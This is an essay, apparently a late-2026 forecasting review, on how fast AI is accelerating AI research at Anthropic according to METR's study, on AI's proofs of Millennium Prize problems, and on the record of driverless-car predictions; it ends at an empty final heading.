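If AI made every researcher at a company three times as fast, progress would speed up by much less than three times. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

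speed of software progress = √(speed of labour × computing power for experiments)

If labour is three times as fast and computing power stays the same, software progresses √3, or about 1.73, times as fast.

Software is also only one source of AI progress. Another is training on more chips, which faster researchers do not speed up. If chips and software had each supplied half of past growth in effective compute, and only software progress became 1.73 times as fast, total progress would be (1 + 1.73)/2, or about 1.37, times as fast.

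The same calculation can be run backwards to find how much faster researchers would have to work to double total progress. Software would have to progress three times as fast, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Researchers would then have to work nine times as fast, since √9 = 3. Cotra allows for software contributing other shares of progress and finds they would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast.

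Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so faster progress uses them up sooner. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so uplift has to keep rising to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, keeping progress doubled takes an uplift of about 10, though the true number could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is encouragingly close, but staff may well exaggerate in such surveys.

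### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

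The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ, but guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

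METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The 1.9 figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison with them is misleading.

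Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. In their 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had asked about progress accelerating more than threefold after AI matched top human researchers. The smaller acceleration at Anthropic seems to have begun before AI reached that level.

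Readers cannot check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a document published in August, it said that AI had sped up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

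Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks it already has.

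### From METR's estimate to a 2027 forecast

Five days after METR published its study, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. The forecast started from an estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's numbers give about the same result. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI was responsible for about 80% of the 0.9 increase, so AI's contribution was a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

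This surprised the group. By Cotra's simple formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up in total progress requires researchers to work nearly six times as fast, even before allowing for diminishing returns. In August, the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The speed-up also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, which the group had thought too fast three months earlier.

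When something happens that a model gave less than 4%, the model may be wrong, but so may the measurement. The group mostly concluded that its model was wrong. It then forecast the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
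| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model in which AI accelerates software research without extra chips | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The AI Futures Model produces many simulated futures. To get the February date, the group kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and took their median date. This is a reasonable way to update a model on new evidence, but these simulations come from the edge of the model's range of outcomes and may share other unusual assumptions. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because those simulations tend to have slower growth.

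Most of the methods give 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic, mostly from a single year, and several use METR's estimate directly.

### Reasons to doubt 2027

The forecasters cite the METR study as their largest single source of evidence, but outsiders can't examine most of what METR saw. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR could share only part of its case publicly. Anthropic had also given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 when it released earlier models. These figures make a simple error by METR less likely, but they come from the same company. Anthropic's public statement in August was more cautious than its private one, which is somewhat reassuring because a company trying to exaggerate its progress would probably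 have done the opposite.

If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure for all developers, the case for 2027 is much weaker. AI alone would account for an acceleration factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement the AI Futures Project gives weight to, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so this result would have surprised few forecasters.

AI may also not be the cause of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores show a similar change in late 2025, and Anthropic may have gained from the same training method a year later. The best scores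 across the industry did not begin to rise four times as fast as before 2024, as one might expect if a second cause had added to the first.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. But it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. The next few models should help settle this, because a better training method would make scores rise along a steeper but straight line, whereas a feedback loop should make the line keep bending upwards.

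METR's chart does not yet clearly distinguish between these possibilities. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that it fits quite well with a jump at Claude Mythos, a larger model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was only a jump, but a single jump would not recur every year.

The index is another weak point because it measures tasks with clear answers, while a SAR also has to choose good questions. METR's November tests of judgement, which Newsroom America reported, suggest that AI is still poor at this. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its benchmark scores, the scores will reach the level that the forecasters associate with a SAR before AI can do the whole job. The forecasters can reply that the scores have risen along with the pace of work at Anthropic, but the published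 evidence of that pace is mostly staff surveys and counts of code.

Computing power could still limit the feedback loop later. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, built the toy model in the table but is less confident than the AI Futures Project. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson accepts that AI will probably automate research sooner than expected. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on what extra labour can achieve with the same chips. The METR study is evidence against the extreme view that more labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some improvements may also work only in much larger training runs, so researchers could not discover them faster without more chips.

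A cap on the pace of progress at several times today's level might not delay a SAR much, because progress is still far below that level. The cap matters more for TED-AI and anything beyond. Diminishing returns could matter sooner. Cotra's argument implies that uplift must keep rising just to maintain the current rate of progress, so a pause in its growth would slow progress again. But each improvement in AI also raises uplift, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

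Other forecasters disagree widely. In May, before the METR study, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of at least 60% in *Import AI 455* that AI would carry out AI research without any humans by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, now expects very rapid progress very soon. The experts on LEAP gave much later dates for a milestone similar to TED-AI, and their answers imply only a 20% chance (a quarter of 80%) that it arrives by 2039. Their question is somewhat stricter, because it requires a commercial product and limits its cost. That could explain a few years of the difference, but hardly more than a decade.

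A deliberate slowdown would also make a 2027 date less likely. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If, for example, a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule this out, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. The group wants a slowdown and argues for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down.

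The forecast is also limited to work inside AI companies, where staff build the tools they use, already have the computing power and need few outside approvals. A SAR would replace AI researchers, but its definition does not require it to treat patients, drive lorries or win the trust of a bank's auditors. Even a TED-AI that could do all white-collar work would not by itself determine when other firms adopt it or when laws allow it to act alone. It might shorten those delays by doing some of the work of adoption, but the forecast dates for AC, SAR and TED-AI do not include them.

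## Mathematics in 2026

At the end of 2024, the median AI researcher thought AI would need about thirty more years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, but AI solved one in 21 months. The effects have been slower to arrive. Many mathematicians now use AI, but they cannot understand its proofs as fast as it produces them, and there is little sign yet of any effect outside mathematics.

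### What forecasters expected

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By 2024 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six were a natural choice for forecasting questions because they are precisely stated and many good mathematicians had failed to solve them.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of this rank. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

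In 2025, the LEAP expert panel forecast an easier milestone, AI that either solves a Millennium problem or "substantially assists" in solving one (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies a median date in the later 2030s. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% by 2040 and another quarter less than 30%.

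Todd, who also forecast for the panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. If the proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, much worse than the score for answering 50%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who did predict something like this, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

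Forecasters also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems that typically take specialists hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024, when OpenAI reported a score of 24% for its model o3. Later forecasts allowed for faster progress and were still too low:

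| Forecaster | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP, members of the public | 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP, experts | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

Only 23% of LEAP's experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

### Results from May to November 2026

AI did well in competitions before it did much research. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that Olympiad problems have known answers, so solving them did not necessarily mean AI would be good at research. Models then solved several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But it was unclear how important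 these problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* noted when introducing a benchmark of unsolved problems.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's better-known conjectures, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the result a significant autonomous contribution to research. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Seven of the ten problems received passing answers across four AI systems, as Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

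The most famous problems still seemed out of reach for AI in early August. As Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI had just announced new results on ten open problems, found with about $2,000 of computing at its usual prices. But the newsletter Understanding AI reported that an OpenAI researcher had mentioned failed attempts on the Millennium problems. AI had also solved only 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's new benchmark, and those were mostly less interesting ones.

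On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's agents proved that it does not, by showing that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem and that a computer checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of an argument. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) adds that the work took 88 hours and cost an estimated $10 million or more. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute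 subject expertise.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined them in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. OpenAI had warned that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

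The release included a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was widely considered the most important open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (inputs for which the function equals zero) determine how regularly prime numbers occur. It says that all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians knew that these zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, but could rule out only a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

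This limits the difference between the actual and predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), or about 10^14 when x = 10^16. The full hypothesis lowers the exponent to 1/2, which reduces the limit to about 10^8, a million times smaller.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to the roundup *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

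*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. If the same share of the remaining 68 is resolved in the next six months, about 46 will still be open in June 2027. That forecast is probably too optimistic, because the problems resolved first were likely easier for AI. But a forecast based on the rate before 2026 would predict far too few solutions.

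### Why the forecasts were so late

Todd blames part of the error on reading benchmark scores on a linear scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just as a rise from 10% to 20% is, but it looks tiny on that scale. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who adds two points a year will expect 12% four years later, while one who doubles the score each year will expect 64%.

This explains only part of the forecast error on FrontierMath. The best reported score rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. Another 16-point rise would give 56% at the end of 2026, and the same percentage increase would give 67%. The actual score was 94% by September. Progress sped up, and Todd admits giving that possibility too little weight. In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between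 the fast trend and the slow one.

Many forecasters, including Todd and some mathematicians, also assumed a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said he expected progress to stay uneven. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of the October result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction".

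The gap may have been narrower than it looked because old ideas, combined well, can settle many open problems. In the same collection, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick from ergodic theory (the study of systems that evolve over long periods) that he had applied in unexpected places. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer considers extremely far apart. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes. Torres cites a number theorist who says the proof of the full hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. A model can learn from nearly all of that work, and few people know all of it well.

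Forecasters may also have pictured AI attempting one typical problem, when the question was whether it would solve any of six. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of being solved within some period, the chance that at least one would be solved is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The chances were not independent, since a better model improves all of them, but AI was still more likely to solve at least one of the six than any particular one. The typical open problem remained hard, and OpenAI's model failed on roughly nine out of ten of the about 4,000 problems it attempted for the October release.

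The most important reason is probably that proofs are easy to check. Once someone has written a problem in Lean, software can accept or reject a proposed proof without a laboratory or a human judge. Companies can therefore reward a model for correct proofs during training, generating as many attempts as their budgets allow. Agents searching for a new proof can also use the check to discard steps that fail and build on those that pass. Drug researchers, by contrast, have to wait for trial results to learn whether an idea works.

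When results are easy to check, a low success rate is also tolerable. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, each success cost about 11 times as much once the failures are counted, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is a small sum for a problem on which specialists may have spent years.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

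The Riemann proof went from release to certification in a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, describe four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement.
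- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Checking the statement matters because software can certify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems. The result on the zeta function carried less of this risk because its statement was nine lines long and used the library's standard definition.

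None of these checks shows why the theorem is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At 100 pages a day, reading it would take almost seven years. Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

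Shorter proofs are easier to understand. Human experts had unpacked the 199-page October paper on the zeta function by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Other papers in the same release were much less readable. The mathematician Melissa Lee, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), says that a senior colleague tried to read one about a favourite problem, and that it "would have gone straight into the bin" if it had arrived at a journal the colleague edited.

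Journals were already receiving more papers. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found in August that submissions to the main preprint server had doubled in some areas of mathematics in less than a year. Unless there are twice as many referees, each must read more or authors must wait longer. AI could relieve some of this pressure. Torres writes that on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, and readers using AI reported problems in it within hours.

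### Prizes, credit and authorship

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for either problem and cannot do so soon. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022). If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in early 2027, the institute could award that prize in early 2029 at the earliest. The two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis has probably not begun, because there is no readable paper to publish.

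The institute intends to keep this pace. In September it called its process "deliberately unhurried" in the *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). On 4 December its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that the principles behind the rules remained valid and that the proof still had to reach "the required state of rigorous human understanding". A forecasting question that resolves when a prize is awarded would therefore stay open for years after one that resolves on a Lean proof.

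It is also unclear who should get the credit. Daily Baltic reports that OpenAI said it would not seek the Navier–Stokes prize. The Clay Institute's rules require it to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) points to the earlier work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Such disputes predate AI. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, declined the prize partly because the institute had not also given it to Richard Hamilton, whose work Perelman considered important to the proof.

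*Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) covers a further dispute about unpublished work. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of work that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet published. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

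Mathematicians and companies follow different conventions on authorship. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported these differences and an estimate that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

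That is very fast diffusion, since AI had become useful for much mathematical research only about a year earlier. Barcode scanners took far longer to spread, but a mathematician needs only a subscription to start using AI and does not have to wait for suppliers or colleagues to change anything. The figure does not measure how much AI contributed to each paper, and it leaves out authors who use AI without disclosing it.

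On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want. In October, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, arguing that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, rejects that argument but agrees that human understanding should stay at the centre of the field.

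Younger mathematicians worry more about jobs. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire (2026) argues that universities employ mathematicians mainly to prove theorems, and that few will pay people just to appreciate and explain the theorems AI has proved. Universities could decide to reward explanation instead, but they plan posts and degrees years ahead.

### Effects on research and on other fields

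AI speeds up some parts of mathematicians' work much more than others. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive with AI, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. AI would produce that gain if it did a third of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged. The rest includes choosing what to prove, reorganising the argument and, above all, understanding it. This is one person's guess, but it suggests why AI could help prove many new theorems without speeding up the whole field by the same amount.

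In an August talk, *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) described a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and the number of papers explodes, yet the field stops advancing. Litt called this a story about existing trends, not a prediction.

Physicists and engineers have seen little benefit so far. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One of them is a method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to split signals into frequencies. In theory it takes fewer steps than the standard method, but the difference is so small that Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. The result on the zeta function guarantees that some algorithms work without random choices, but Leech and colleagues point out that the versions with random choices are already fast. The Navier–Stokes proof concerns idealised fluids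 and does not mean that simulations of aircraft or weather are wrong. Engineers have long used approximations without knowing whether solutions to the exact equations could blow up.

Aaronson argues against judging mathematics by its immediate uses. If people came to understand the ideas in all 372 sets of results, some would probably find practical uses for them. That could take decades, or much less time if AI also applies the ideas.

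Forecasters could make predictions about the effects of AI mathematics checkable by asking about specific changes. In engineering, a widely used software library might adopt an algorithm that AI discovered in 2026, and tests might show that it saves time on ordinary problems. Physicists might use one of the new theorems to make a prediction they could not make before, and then test it experimentally. High citation counts would be weaker evidence, because authors can cite a famous theorem without needing it.

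AI-written homework solutions would show only that students have access to the capability. A better test of its effect on learning would compare similar classes with and without AI tutors by giving students the same examination, without AI, some months later. If a graduate textbook included a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis that students could follow, that would show that people had absorbed at least some of what Claude found.

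## Driverless cars

Software can check a finished proof on a computer, but a driverless car's safety record takes millions of miles to build up on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Driverless cars also have a longer public record of dated forecasts than any other physical use of AI, and most of the famous forecasts were years too early.

Scoring these forecasts requires distinguishing two levels of automation. A Level 4 car drives itself with no human supervision under certain conditions, for example within one city. Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are Level 4. A Level 5 car could drive unsupervised anywhere, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

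### Promises from 2012 to 2020

| Date | Speaker | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | You can "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people experience driverless cars | 2017 | About three years late |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed; Tesla's first public rides without a monitor came in January 2026 |
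| August 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up the project in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
| November 2017 | General Motors | A large driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Missed; its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
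| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Missed; Waymo provided over 70,000 a day in November 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis "next year for sure" | 2020 | Missed; Tesla had about 20 unsupervised cars in June 2026 |

Only Brin's forecast was arguably right. In 2017 Waymo, formerly Google's car project, began giving rides to selected families near Phoenix, but with an employee in the driver's seat. His forecast came true if those rides count as the "experience" he predicted.

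These are famous promises by people selling cars or shares, so they do not show what forecasters in general believed. None included a probability. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, gave a better forecast in March 2016, when he said the wait could be three years in some places and thirty in others. But a year earlier he had said his team was committed to making sure his son, then 11, would never need a driving licence.

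### Waymo's progress since 2009

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in one of its cars, the first such ride on a public road. Waymo launched a paid service around Phoenix in December 2018, though employees still sat behind the wheel on most trips. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. According to IIHS, Waymo added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles a year later and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024.

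The lag from the first driverless ride to a public driverless service was therefore five years. Growth was slow at first, then very fast. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that Waymo could reach a million by early 2026 at that rate. Rides had doubled about every five months, so two more doublings would have reached a million by then. But in February 2026 Waymo reported just over 400,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* in Fortune (Hong, 2026). By November the figure was more than half a million.

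Waymo operated in 15 American cities by late 2026. It does not publish fleet sizes by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's September estimates of over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars. In California alone, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

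### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla relies on cameras and much less detailed maps, which makes its cars cheaper. It began a robotaxi trial in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. Musk planned to have 500 cars there by the end of that year, and in July he said Tesla's robotaxis would probably be available to half of the US population by then. A year later, Tesla had expanded to only a handful of other cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). About 20 Tesla cars were running without monitors in June 2026, according to 刘's *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (2026). At the time, Texas had 42 registered robotaxis from Tesla and 577 from Waymo.

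In July Tesla said its unsupervised cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers in Waymo's cities would have a one in five chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash. They have about 4.06 such crashes per million miles, or 1.5 per 380,000. By 3 September the fleet had passed a million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), a distance Waymo drives in California in about three days.

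The Chinese operators are much closer to Waymo in scale. Baidu, the largest, reported over 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, the level Waymo had reached that April. Its newest model costs under $30,000 to build. Another operator, Pony.ai, said in November 2025 that its latest cars were covering their costs in Guangzhou. But Chinese operators publish far less crash data than Waymo, so their safety is hard to compare.

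### From demonstration to service

Early demonstrations impressed people partly because serious mistakes are rare even for bad drivers. By 2010 Google's cars had driven 1,000 miles without anyone intervening. Human drivers crash 4.06 times per million miles, so a car that crashed 50 times as often would still have about an 80% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash.

Most of the remaining work was on situations that a car meets only occasionally, and Waymo still has trouble with some of them. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Nobody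 was hurt in the construction zone. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents and resumed them from late July after changing its software and procedures, but the changes evidently did not solve the problem.

Each new city also takes preparation. In Germany, Waymo planned to start by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Permits can add time, and one bad crash can end a company's service. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the state's governor suspended Uber's tests. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

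Costs can limit the growth of driverless car services even when the cars drive well. Pony.ai's finance chief told a newspaper that these costs include charging, insurance, maintenance, parking and remote staff as well as the price of the car. In California last quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about four times per hundred rides, and the cars drove nearly 48% of their miles without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

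### How many miles show that a car is safe

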